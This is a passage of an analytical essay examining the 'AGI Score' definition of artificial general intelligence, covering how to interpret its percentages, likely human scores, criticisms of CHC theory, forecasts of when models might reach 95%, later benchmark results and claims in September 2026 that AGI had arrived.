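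GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't show how much of the work needed to reach 100% has been done, because nobody knows how hard the remaining points will be to gain. If each missing point takes three times as much work as each point GPT-5 already has, its makers have done 57 / (57 + 3 × 43) = 31% of the work. If each missing point takes a third as much, they have done 57 / (57 + 43/3) = 80%. The true figure could also be well outside that range.

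Exam marks have the same limitation, and people still find them useful. A student who gets 57% on a history exam is not 57% of the way to being a historian. The AGI Score is a reasonable count of tasks if it is read like an exam mark. Bender goes further and rejects the idea that today's AI and human cognition lie on a single scale. That objection would be a serious problem if the score measured distance to general intelligence, but a count of tasks doesn't need such a scale.

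Hanna asks why 99% wouldn't count as AGI, and whether the score should come with confidence intervals. The objection has merit because small slips could keep a very capable system from scoring 100%. If a system had a 98% chance of full marks in each of the 47 cells, and the results were independent, its chance of full marks in all of them would be 0.98⁴⁷, or about 39%, so it would fail to qualify as AGI in most gradings. At 99% per cell, it would still fail 38% of the time. Examiners could reduce the problem by grading the system several times or by setting the threshold for AGI slightly below 100%.

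### What would a typical graduate score?

Hendrycks and colleagues report no total score for any person, although they define AGI by comparison with a "well-educated adult". They chose abilities that well-educated people often have, but it could still be extremely rare for one person to have all of them.

Some of the pass marks are so high that many well-educated adults would miss them. A person has to reach the 90th percentile of the population on both the verbal and the visual puzzles to get all 4 points for induction. Someone at the median gets 2 points, the same as GPT-5. Even if graduates average one standard deviation above the population and vary as much as everyone else, about 61% of them would fall short of the 90th percentile on either type of puzzle taken alone.

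For fluency and speed, worth 16 points together, the standard is roughly what a typical well-educated adult can do. If examiners apply it strictly, about half of well-educated adults will fail each task, so as a group they will average about 8 points out of 16. To get all 16, a person has to be at least average at everything from reading speed to sketching designs.

The two theory-of-mind benchmarks have pass marks at "human level", and a system has to pass both. If that level is the human average and scores follow a normal distribution, the share of people who pass both is

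1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

where r is the correlation between the two tests. With r = 0.5, this comes to exactly one third. Two thirds of people would get no points for understanding what others believe.

The table gives a rough estimate for a typical college graduate who hasn't prepared. The ranges are guesses based on the pass rules.

| Domain | Likely points | Why a graduate would lose points |
|---|---|---|
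| General Knowledge | 4–7 | Few people could get a 5 on AP exams in several subjects years after school |
| Reading and Writing Ability | 8–10 | Missed typos in long documents, or a mediocre essay |
| Mathematical Ability | 4–6 | Competition problems and forgotten calculus |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 3–8 | Pass marks at or above the human average |
| Working Memory | 6–9 | Image editing, and tracking sights and sounds at the same time |
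| Long-Term Memory Storage | 4–8 | Recalling 90% of a word list or an exact design days later |
| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 3–8 | Average fluency, and guessing instead of admitting ignorance |
| Visual Processing | 4–7 | Few people can produce a realistic image or video on request |
| Auditory Processing | 7–10 | Poor pitch or rhythm, and errors in transcribing noisy speech |
| Speed | 3–7 | Pass marks near the average for well-educated adults |
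| **Total** | **46–80** | |

Nobody is likely to be at the bottom or the top of every range, so a score between 55% and 75% is more plausible. Hanna responded "I couldn't tell you" to a sample question about the goals of the Congress of Vienna in 1815.

If this estimate is even roughly right, it is wrong to say that GPT-5 has 57% of a graduate's abilities. If graduates averaged 65%, GPT-5 would have 88% of their points. Even then, the two wouldn't be nearly equal, because they would earn their points for different abilities. GPT-5 would be much better at calculus but, unlike the graduate, wouldn't remember what happened last week.

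The 100% mark describes a composite that few if any real people match, so "well-educated adult" is a misleading name for it. Examiners could easily find out how misleading by grading a sample of graduates. If they graded 100 and the totals had a standard deviation of 10 points, the sample average would be within about 2 points of the average for all graduates. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks, which would allow a direct comparison. Without one, the total doesn't show whether a system at 80% is below or above the people it is supposed to match.

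### Disputes over CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues cite five works when they introduce CHC theory, four of which McGrew wrote or co-wrote. They also refer readers to articles from 2019 that criticize the theory, including one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

Critics in that debate said that the theory explains little, makes no testable predictions, and is too closely tied to one set of tests, the Woodcock–Johnson battery. They also pointed out that independent researchers had not consistently found the same factors. Their most important complaint was that nobody had shown the theory to be useful for identifying and helping students with learning disabilities.

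Critics of the Woodcock–Johnson, a test battery that McGrew helped write, say its developers designed the tests to fit the theory and then used the results to confirm it. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) accepts that this complaint had some force in the early years but calls it "now moot" because many other researchers have since adopted the theory. The best evidence for McGrew's view is a study of six batteries and more than 3,900 people, which supported the theory's classification of all but 1 of 66 tests.

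That is good evidence that the categories describe how people's scores cluster. It doesn't resolve the complaint about explanation, since a theory can classify tests correctly without explaining what happens in the mind when someone takes them. But some of these complaints hardly matter for the AGI Score, which is a checklist of abilities. A checklist has to cover the important abilities and divide them sensibly, but it doesn't have to explain them or help a struggling student.

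The division into ten domains is a weakness, because the number of domains determines the weights. Carroll's version of the theory had eight broad abilities, and a later update proposed 16, according to *Giftedness*, a review of theories of exceptional ability. With equal weights, each ability would be worth 12.5% of the total under Carroll's list, 10% under the list in the AGI Score, and 6.25% under the longer one. The disagreement over how to divide human abilities therefore affects a model's score.

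McGrew also reports that Richard Woodcock, the battery's lead author, agreed on the theory's name, "CHC", with Horn and Carroll in 1999 to make it easier to discuss two tests that the same publisher was developing. Neither Horn nor Carroll meant the name to signal that they agreed, and McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC "theories" in the plural. Carroll favored a general factor but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Cattell preferred several general capacities to a single one. *Overemphasized "g"*, an article on the general factor, reports that Cattell broadly agreed with Horn, and that both thought the broad abilities more informative than any general factor.

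The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory supports the ten separate scores better than it supports their total. Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which suggests a single underlying power. Raymond Cattell and John Horn, two of the three psychologists the theory is named after, would have disagreed that intelligence has one.

### Could a real AGI fail?

A machine that is intelligent in a different way from people could also fail a test modeled on them. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, an alien species lives in packs of wolf-like animals. A lone animal is about as clever as a wolf, but four or five that exchange thoughts by sound form a single person. An AI could similarly consist of several simple parts that are intelligent only together. If examiners treated the links between the parts as external tools and switched them off, the system would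 fail.

Whether this counts against the definition depends on what it claims. There are at least three possibilities:

- Some AGIs will score 100%.
- Every system that scores 100% is an AGI.
- Every AGI will score 100%.

The pack-like AI is a counterexample to only the last claim. Hendrycks and colleagues don't distinguish between the three claims, but their argument depends on the last one. They use GPT-5's missing points as evidence that it is not an AGI and that a substantial gap remains, which follows only if an AGI would have earned those points. If a high score were sufficient for being an AGI but not necessary, GPT-5 could score 57% and still be one.

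A blind adult can't earn the 10 points for Visual Processing, the 4 for visual working memory, the 2 for picture puzzles, or the 2 for tasks that combine sights with words or sounds. That limits the total to 82%, before counting any points lost on speed tests, yet nobody would conclude that a blind scientist lacks general intelligence. Hanna and Bender raise a similar problem with a speed task that requires naming the color of a green square, which people with red-green color blindness may find hard.

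Bender also imagines a system built out of rocks and tides that could do everything an AGI should do, but over geological time. Bender sees no reason to deny that it would be an AGI. It would lose the 10 points for Speed and probably the 6 for fluency, which also depends on quick answers, and so score at most 84%.

The best defense of counting speed is that Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure human-level AI, which includes doing things in a reasonable time. Someone who needs a century to answer a question can't hold a conversation. This argument justifies giving zero to the rocks and tides, but the pass rule also gives zero to a system that takes twice as long as a person.

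A narrower claim would be that the score measures how closely a system's range of abilities resembles a person's. That would leave open whether a very different system might also be generally intelligent, but the name "AGI Score" implies a broader claim.

### The charge of eugenics

Hanna and Bender's harshest criticism is that the attempt to define and measure intelligence is "a eugenic project at its root". Eugenics is the idea that societies should "improve" humanity by influencing who has children, and its supporters have used intelligence tests to rank people and races.

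Bender and Hanna's evidence about the theory's founders comes from Wikipedia. William Tucker and Barry Mehler accused Cattell of mixing eugenics with Beyondism, a religion he invented. Tucker noted that Cattell thanked prominent white supremacists in the preface to a book on Beyondism. Cattell responded to the accusations and later withdrew from consideration for an award after Mehler campaigned against him. Carroll was one of 52 people who signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that followed the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence, class and race. Bender describes the statement as an endorsement of the book's claims about race. Hanna adds that the charge doesn't depend on the founders' views, because the harm lies in ranking people on a single scale.

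The history deserves attention, especially from anyone who might use these tests to judge people, but it doesn't determine whether a test is valid. The correlations among test scores are the same whatever Cattell believed, and other researchers can check them. Bender is also wrong to describe the theory as a way of ranking people by one general factor, since Horn rejected that factor outright and Cattell preferred several.

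Old prejudices can still affect validity if they influenced which abilities count and whose knowledge is standard. Examiners can check the tests for this influence. Hanna and Bender point out that the history questions cover European, US, world and art history because those are the AP exams American schools offer. They also argue that scoring speed penalizes disability. Hendrycks and colleagues admit the cultural bias but don't discuss disability.

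The AGI Score ranks only machines, apart from the population percentiles it borrows for the matrix puzzles. Scoring people would increase the ethical risk. A human baseline would make the percentage much easier to interpret, but it would also encourage comparisons that rank a blind graduate below a chatbot. Researchers could publish averages for groups of volunteers but not individual totals.

### A comparison with other definitions

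*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) rates five families of AGI definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. It marks each family high, partial or low on five criteria. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues represents the "psychometric" family.

| Family and example | Clear test | Required breadth | Position on autonomy | Precise standard | Stability over time |
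|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels: Google DeepMind's ladder | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric: the AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency: ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

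The psychometric family ties for the best marks with the learning-efficiency family, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The psychometric family gets only a partial mark on autonomy because Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. It also gets a partial mark on stability because they can change the weights, the adapted tests and the conditions for memory.

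Aguilera Briones then applies the families to a common argument, that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance family could support this argument. The psychometric family doesn't, because it requires parity across all ten domains. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge the argument publicly until its supporters specify the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and who certifies the result, but doesn't conclude that the argument is false.

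Aguilera Briones gives the AGI Score high marks, but not for construct validity. Standardized tests give reproducible procedures, Aguilera Briones writes, but nobody has established whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines as in people. This agrees with Bender's objection, though the overall rating is much more favorable. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and assigned every mark, and acknowledges that independent raters have yet to try the method.

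Two of the marks look too generous. The high mark for a precise standard depends on the claim that the well-educated adult is "specified against population norms", but Hendrycks and colleagues provide no such norms for most cells and no human total. The high mark for a clear test is also doubtful, since examiners award 37 of the points by judging example tasks, and the matrix puzzles are private. Under Aguilera Briones's rules, a definition that leaves such details open gets a partial mark. If both marks were lowered, the AGI Score would do worse than Google DeepMind's ladder on autonomy and no better on any other criterion. However, the ladder's high mark for breadth is also questionable, because the ladder lacks the list of tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues provide.

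## Later models, and forecasts of when the score will reach 95%

The day after the paper appeared, its co-author Adam Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast comes at the end of the essay by Khoja and Hiscott. Hendrycks contributed to the draft, but the forecast is Khoja's alone.

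These numbers leave a 20% chance that no model reaches 95% by the end of 2030. They also imply that the odds improve with time. If no model has reached 95% by the end of 2028, Khoja's figures give a 60% chance that one will in the following two years. A constant monthly chance, starting in October 2025, would give only about 35%. Rising odds make sense for a target that requires many separate abilities, because no model can reach it until the slowest of them has developed.

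Every cell awards whole points, so "above 95%" means at least 96, and a successor to GPT-5 would have to keep its 57 points and gain 39 of the 43 it lacks. If the successor had the same independent chance of gaining each missing point by the end of 2028, that chance would have to be about 89% to give it even odds of reaching 96. Real points aren't independent, since one advance in vision or memory could add several at once, but for the forecast to come true, the successor could still miss no more than four points across all areas.

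### Sorting the gaps by the kind of advance they need

Khoja and Hiscott sort the abilities GPT-5 lacks by the kind of progress each would need: business-as-usual research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of pretrained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They think only memory storage needs a standard breakthrough and none of the abilities needs a paradigm shift.

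| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacks | Advance needed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Memory Storage | 10 | Standard breakthrough | Models stop learning after training, but big companies are working on it |
| Speed | 7 | Ordinary engineering | Models get faster and cheaper every year at a given level of performance |
| Working Memory | 6 | Ordinary engineering | Models already match people when the material is text |
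| Long-Term Memory Retrieval | 6 | Ordinary engineering | Some models already hallucinate much less than GPT-5 |
| Visual Processing | 6 | Ordinary engineering | Results on spatial puzzles are rising quickly |
| Auditory Processing | 4 | Ordinary engineering | Companies have given sound a low priority |
| On-the-Spot Reasoning | 3 | Ordinary engineering | The remaining failures look like failures of sight |
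| General Knowledge | 1 | Not discussed | None |

If ordinary engineering supplied all 33 points outside memory storage, the total would be 90%. Reaching 96% would then take at least 6 of the 10 points for memory storage, so the forecast can't come true without the breakthrough. Suppose the engineering has an 80% chance of being ready by the end of 2028 and the breakthrough is independent of it. For Khoja's 50% to hold, the breakthrough would need about a 63% chance (0.5 / 0.8) of arriving by then. That is high for an advance that Khoja and Hiscott call the most uncertain of all.

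Their evidence for the breakthrough is mostly that leaders of AI companies want it. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named memory as a key missing capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, talking about GPT-6, said "People want memory." Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a model might update its own weights as it processes its context window. Amodei's remark at least describes a method, which is close to what the definition requires. A product feature that saves notes about the user could meet the demand Altman described, but it would score no points under the rule against workarounds.

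The sorting is a sensible way to decide which gaps matter most, but it doesn't produce a date. Khoja and Hiscott give only one example of a standard breakthrough, the reasoning models of 2024, and one example is too few to estimate how often such advances happen. Khoja must have added a judgment about how long each kind of progress takes, but the essay doesn't explain it.

### Karpathy's decade, Khoja's later note and an outside view

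Khoja and Hiscott contrast their forecast with that of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had just said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that AGI was about a decade away and complained of "over-predictions in the industry". Amodei, however, had written that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AI to surpass Nobel laureates in many fields by late 2026 or 2027.

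Khoja and Hiscott concede that their definition may not match what Karpathy or Amodei has in mind. They still conclude that AGI is likely to arrive "much sooner" than a decade from now, treating Karpathy's estimate as if it were about their score. A person could consistently expect a model to score 96% in 2029 and Karpathy's kind of AGI to arrive in 2035, because a model could pass every task on the list and still do the job of an employee or scientist badly.

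A reposted copy of Khoja and Hiscott's essay includes a later note on the forecast, undated but written no later than July 2026, in which Khoja reports being "more confident" because of the latest models. Khoja doesn't name those models or give their scores. The two probabilities are unchanged, although someone who had become more optimistic would normally raise the 50%, so Khoja may have meant that the estimate now seemed less likely to be badly wrong. Khoja also sets the threshold at 95 or more instead of above 95, which makes the target one point easier.

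In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that he expected OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5's 57%, "especially for memory", but doubted that it would reach 100%. He was imagining the model running in a harness that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Such a harness supplies memory from outside the model, so Hendrycks and colleagues would probably exclude much of the gain he expected.

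Todd also guesses that a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Todd's list of weaknesses supports this. The AGI Score covers two of them, poor visual navigation and not knowing how sure to be of a statement. But the list also includes managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat, and the score has no separate cell for either.

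Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research and development before 2029. Khoja's 50% estimate has the same deadline but concerns a different milestone, so the two don't contradict each other. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can run the whole research cycle without people, and say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. If one arrived first, it might speed up work on the missing points, in which case forecasts based on the pace of human researchers would give too late a date.

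### Drawing a line through two scores

A simpler forecast uses only the two published scores. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 38 points to 95% would take

38 / (30 / 29) ≈ 37 months

and a model would reach 95% in about September 2028. That is only a few months before the date to which Khoja gives even odds. The agreement is weak support for Khoja, because equally simple ways of extending the same two results give very different answers:

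| What continues at the same rate | Result |
|---|---|
| The total score | 95% in September 2028 |
| The total score, minus the 12 points GPT-5 gained for images and sound | 95% in September 2030 |
| Each domain separately, up to 10 points | Never above 77%, reached in late 2032 |

The middle row leaves out the points gained from new kinds of input, since OpenAI can add sight and hearing to a text model only once. This row is probably too pessimistic, because GPT-5 still has many visual and auditory points to gain.

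In the last row, three domains never improve. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, so a line through each pair of scores is flat and the 23 points missing from these domains are never gained. That forecast is unrealistic for speed, which improves with every generation of hardware. It is a reasonable caution for memory storage, because two scores of zero give no information about when a model will earn its first point. Extrapolating the total score hides this problem, because it uses past gains in mathematics and hearing to project future gains in memory, even though GPT-5 already has the maximum score in mathematics.

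The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier models would have expected less than half the progress that followed.

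GPT-4 came out before that change and GPT-5 after it, so the line between their AGI Scores averages a slow period and a fast one. On this evidence alone, the score could reach 95% before September 2028. But Epoch AI's index and the AGI Score measure different things, and faster progress on the index doesn't necessarily lead to more AGI Score points for memory or reading clocks.

### Scores and test results after GPT-5

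In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues considered a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year" because it would require solving several grand challenges, including intuitive physics, spatial navigation, hallucinations and continual learning. In August 2026, their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The AI Dashboard, which the Center for AI Safety launched in late 2025, is the place to look for a newer official score. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it tracks the industry's progress toward AGI under this definition. It also ranks models on five vision benchmarks, which cover embodied reasoning, navigation, mental visualization, intuitive physics and puzzles. These are close to the visual abilities GPT-5 lacked. At the launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both text and vision, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on both. On some tests,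 Gemini 3 Pro beat models only weeks older by ten points or more.

That is quick progress, and the results are comparable because the center runs all the tests itself. But the dashboard ranks models by their average, while the AGI Score has a separate pass mark for each benchmark. The 2 points for visual reasoning require a pass on all five benchmarks, so a model with a high average can still miss them by failing the hardest one.

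The hardest test may be ClockBench, which measures how well models read analog clocks. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, people score 90.7%. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL, scored 39.4%, less than half the pass mark, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.9%. The best result when the benchmark launched in 2025 was 13.3%, according to The Decoder, so the record has nearly tripled. Some of that rise may not be progress, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than the benchmark, now scores 18.9%, above the best result at launch.

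Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help models read clocks. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8% on ClockBench, but GPT-5 set to reason at length scored only 11.1%. Qwen 3-VL shows the same pattern, with 14.4% for its "Thinking" version. Longer reasoning was probably the main cause of GPT-5's gains in mathematics and logic, but if it makes models worse at reading clocks, companies will need a different advance to earn these 2 points. All of these models date from 2025, however, so the results may be out of date.

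SpatialViz-Bench, another benchmark in the same cell, tests whether a model can mentally rotate, fold and animate objects. People score about 82% on it, according to Epoch AI, so many adults would fall short of the 80% pass mark. The models tested in the benchmark's own paper score far lower than people.

To earn the point for spatial navigation memory, a model has to pass MindCube and VSI-Bench. In MindCube, the model sees a few views of a scene and has to work out where things are, or how the scene would look after a move, including parts that no picture shows. The pass mark is above 90% on a small version of the test. Epoch AI puts people at about 95% on a subset of MindCube, with the leading models still far below them. On VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms, people average about 79%, slightly under the pass mark of 80%, so a typical adult might fail to earn this point too.

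Models have improved much more on abstract puzzles. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026. One version of GPT-5 had scored about 18%. Testers usually give language models the puzzles' colored grids as rows of numbers, so the gain is better evidence of reasoning than of visual ability. Khoja and Hiscott had treated the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of visual induction, but the gain does not necessarily mean that newer models would earn the 2 induction points GPT-5 lacks, because those points were probably for puzzles shown as pictures.

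Ordinary vision has also improved, but that may not affect the score. In *Vision Evals*, a set of tests from Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 84.7% for finding and labeling objects in images. GPT-5 already had the 2 perception points that such skills alone can earn, and the other 2 also depend on spotting physically impossible videos.

### A rough estimate for a model of late 2026

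The table below estimates how many points a strong model of late 2026 might add to GPT-5's 57 in the cells with some relevant evidence. The estimates assume that the rule against workarounds applies.

| Cell | Points GPT-5 lacks | Evidence | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 2 | The best ClockBench result above is 39.4%, so results on SPACE, CharXiv and ERQA wouldn't matter | 0 |
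| Spatial navigation memory | 1 | Models are far below people on MindCube | 0 |
| Induction | 2 | A large gain on ARC-AGI-2, but probably with text | 0 to 2 |
| Adaptation | 1 | GPT-6 Astra's strong results on the ARC-AGI-3 games | 1 |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | GPT-5 was far from the SimpleQA pass mark, but Claude models were already close to human rates in 2025 | 0 or 4 |
| Perception | 2 | The best models of 2025 were barely above chance on IntPhys 2 | 0 or 2 |
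| Long-Term Memory Storage | 10 | Product memory counts as a workaround | 0 |

The gains add up to between 1 and 9 points, for a total score of 58% to 66%. Hallucinations are the largest source of uncertainty because they are scored all or nothing.

GPT-5 also lacks 21 points in cells that this evidence doesn't cover, such as those for rhythm, musical judgment, quick reactions and remembering sounds. If a newer model gained a third to two thirds of those points, its total would be between 65% and 80%. Product memory might add another 3 to 6 points without the ban, making the range 68% to 86%. These are guesses, and the share of the 21 points is the weakest of them. But even the top of that range is 10 points short of 96%.

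The range is also too wide to test the forecasts. For December 2026, the line through the total score predicts about 74% and the lines through the separate domains predict about 67%, and both figures fall within the range. Grading one current model on all 47 cells could settle the matter, and the memory storage score would be more informative than the total. If the model scored its first few points on memory storage without a workaround, that would be good evidence for Khoja's timetable. If it reached 80% overall but scored zero on memory storage again, the forecast would still depend on a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

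### The claims that AGI arrived in September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the presentation with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about history rather than a measurement. Brockman had said only that people might someday look back on Astra, or on that moment, as the beginning. In an interview, he went further: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, then said that "AGI has arrived."

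Neither of them gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted on September 10. Brockman described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to Bauschard. Without a definition or a test, the claim is hard to refute. This kind of vagueness led Hendrycks and colleagues to write a definition with pass marks.

Under their definition, Astra would have to score 100%, including all 10 points for long-term memory storage. The results that the AGI Society collected for Astra are impressive, but most of them concern abilities for which GPT-5 already had full marks or for which the AGI Score has no cell:

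| Benchmark | Astra's result | Missing AGI Score points it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 97.6% | None, since GPT-5 had all 10 for mathematics |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 57.2% | None, since GPT-5 had full marks for academic subjects |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, technical work on a computer's command line | 57.9% | None |
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 72.6% | Mainly the 1 point for moving a pointer |
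| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | The 1 point for adaptation |

A model can therefore make the kind of progress that persuaded Brockman and Huang while its AGI Score barely moves. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept this, since they set out to measure human versatility and left measuring economic value to others. But in this dispute, their score can show only which human abilities Astra may still lack, and almost nothing about how far Astra exceeds people in other areas.

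Astra also wasn't clearly ahead of its competitors. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), though Astra cost about 40% as much per task. If this kind of broad ability makes Astra an AGI, the case for calling Fable 5.1 one is nearly as strong.

Within days of these statements, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. This caution also applies to the AGI Score, since a company could easily have one model that speaks well, another that makes videos and a third that proves theorems, but none that does all three.

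Bauschard, who writes about education, calls Astra "Proto-AGI". On this view, Astra is a major advance in using computers and learning quickly, but the public evidence doesn't show human-level ability across the full range of real life. Bauschard also cites two standards from Hassabis. The first is consistency, which rules out a system that is brilliant in one setting and helpless in another. The uneven results in the AGI Score fit that description. The second is invention, which Hassabis imagines testing by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. The AGI Score includes no comparable test, so a model could score 100% and still fail the one Hassabis describes.

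The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over many decades. They include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. For both, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. It adds that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

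Another test on the society's list comes from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who proposed ten very different tasks and said success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus, one of the AGI Score's 33 authors, cited these tasks in responding to Huang. A system could fail two of the ten tasks and still meet this standard, but failing one card-sorting test could keep it from reaching 100% on the AGI Score.

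## How the press and researchers used the numbers

Hendrycks and colleagues ask anyone reporting an AGI Score to include the ten domain scores as well, because the total can hide a severe weakness. They only partly followed this advice in their own publicity, and their way of writing the scores has misled at least one news outlet.

### How the authors presented the totals

The abstract ends with the two totals, which the authors say "concretely quantify" both rapid progress and the remaining gap. It also calls the models' abilities "jagged" and names memory storage as a critical weakness, so people who read only the abstract still learn the most important thing about the profile. The ten domain scores come two pages later. Many readers will never reach the warning that the total "could be misleading", which is in a paragraph on limitations near the end of the main text.

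In publicizing the paper, Hendrycks described GPT-4 as "27% of the way to AGI", which treats a count of points as a distance. The paper encourages the same reading by stating that the framework helps to assess "how far we are from AGI".

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives more of the profile. It explains that models do well in mathematics and in reading and writing but can't store long-term memories, and that long context windows compensate for this without fixing it. But it gives a score only for memory storage, and it leaves out the warning about the total. It also calls GPT-5 "anticipated", although OpenAI had released the model two months earlier, so a reader could mistake the 58% for a forecast.

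One subscriber commented that "you either have AGI or you don't", then conceded that people need some indicator of progress. The definition is meant to accommodate both points, since only 100% counts as AGI and lower scores are supposed to show progress.

The project's website comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, because it shows their chart of the ten domains along with the totals. Hanna and Bender dismiss the page as an advertisement.

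The correction to GPT-5's total is also incomplete. The current paper gives 57% in the abstract and the summary table but 58% in the discussion, so someone who quotes 58% today may have read the latest version.

### How 9 out of 10 became 9%

GPT-5 earned 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge, one of its best results. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr wrongly reported that the model's "overall correct rate is only 9%" in that domain.

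The mistake is easy to make because Hendrycks and colleagues write each domain score as a percentage of the whole AGI Score, so the highest possible score in a domain is 10%. In their summary table, GPT-5 has 9% for General Knowledge, 10% for Mathematical Ability and 0% for Long-Term Memory Storage. Someone who reads these as ordinary test results will conclude that GPT-5 fails nearly every mathematics question, when it has the maximum score. The overall result in the table is the sum of the ten domain scores, 57%. If they were ordinary test results, it would be their average, 5.7%.

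Reporting GPT-5's 9 points out of 10 as a "correct rate" of 90% would also be wrong, because the pass marks and the caps on some subjects mean that the points don't show what share of the questions it answered correctly. Writing the score as "9/10" would prevent the first mistake but probably not this one.

The misreading also hides the contrast between GPT-5's strong general knowledge and its missing long-term memory, because 9% and 0% would both be very poor scores out of 100.

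### Forum readers and a university course

In *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic quotes both totals correctly and agrees that neither model is an AGI. The critic also grants that a system scoring 100% would have to be as versatile as a human, but calls the definition "very broken" and objects that it is "anthropocentric".

In a thread about the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, another forum user gave the paper's sample questions about films to the Chinese language model DeepSeek, with no internet search. DeepSeek answered some of them correctly from what it had learned in training. One question didn't require knowing which film it was about.

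This could affect GPT-5's score. One of the 4 points for visual working memory is for answering questions about a long video, and the example question asks who took credit for levitating Nessarose in the movie *Wicked*. A model can learn the answer from a plot summary. GPT-5 earned one of the 4 points, and if it was this one, the point may reflect learned facts about a famous film rather than the ability to follow a video. The user's quick trial is weak evidence, but the flaw is plausible, and examiners can avoid it by using new footage.

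In March 2026, Michael Wollowski also presented the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues to students at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana. On one slide, he repeated the claim that CHC theory is the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

### Why a co-author still disputes that AGI has arrived

Gary Marcus signed a definition under which a system is an AGI if it passes a long list of tests. In 2026, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that test results can't establish general intelligence. They were answering an essay in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argue that AI already has human-level intelligence and count success on the Turing test as evidence.

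Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have since weakened the term. They add that companies train models on benchmarks or on similar material, so a high score may not carry over to the real world. More fundamentally, they argue that different processes can produce the same behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that they reason abstractly about people.

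They give a more recent example from a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. A test that scored only the verdicts would not measure this difference. The AGI Score would measure some of it, because 4 of its points depend on not making things up. GPT-5 received none of those points.

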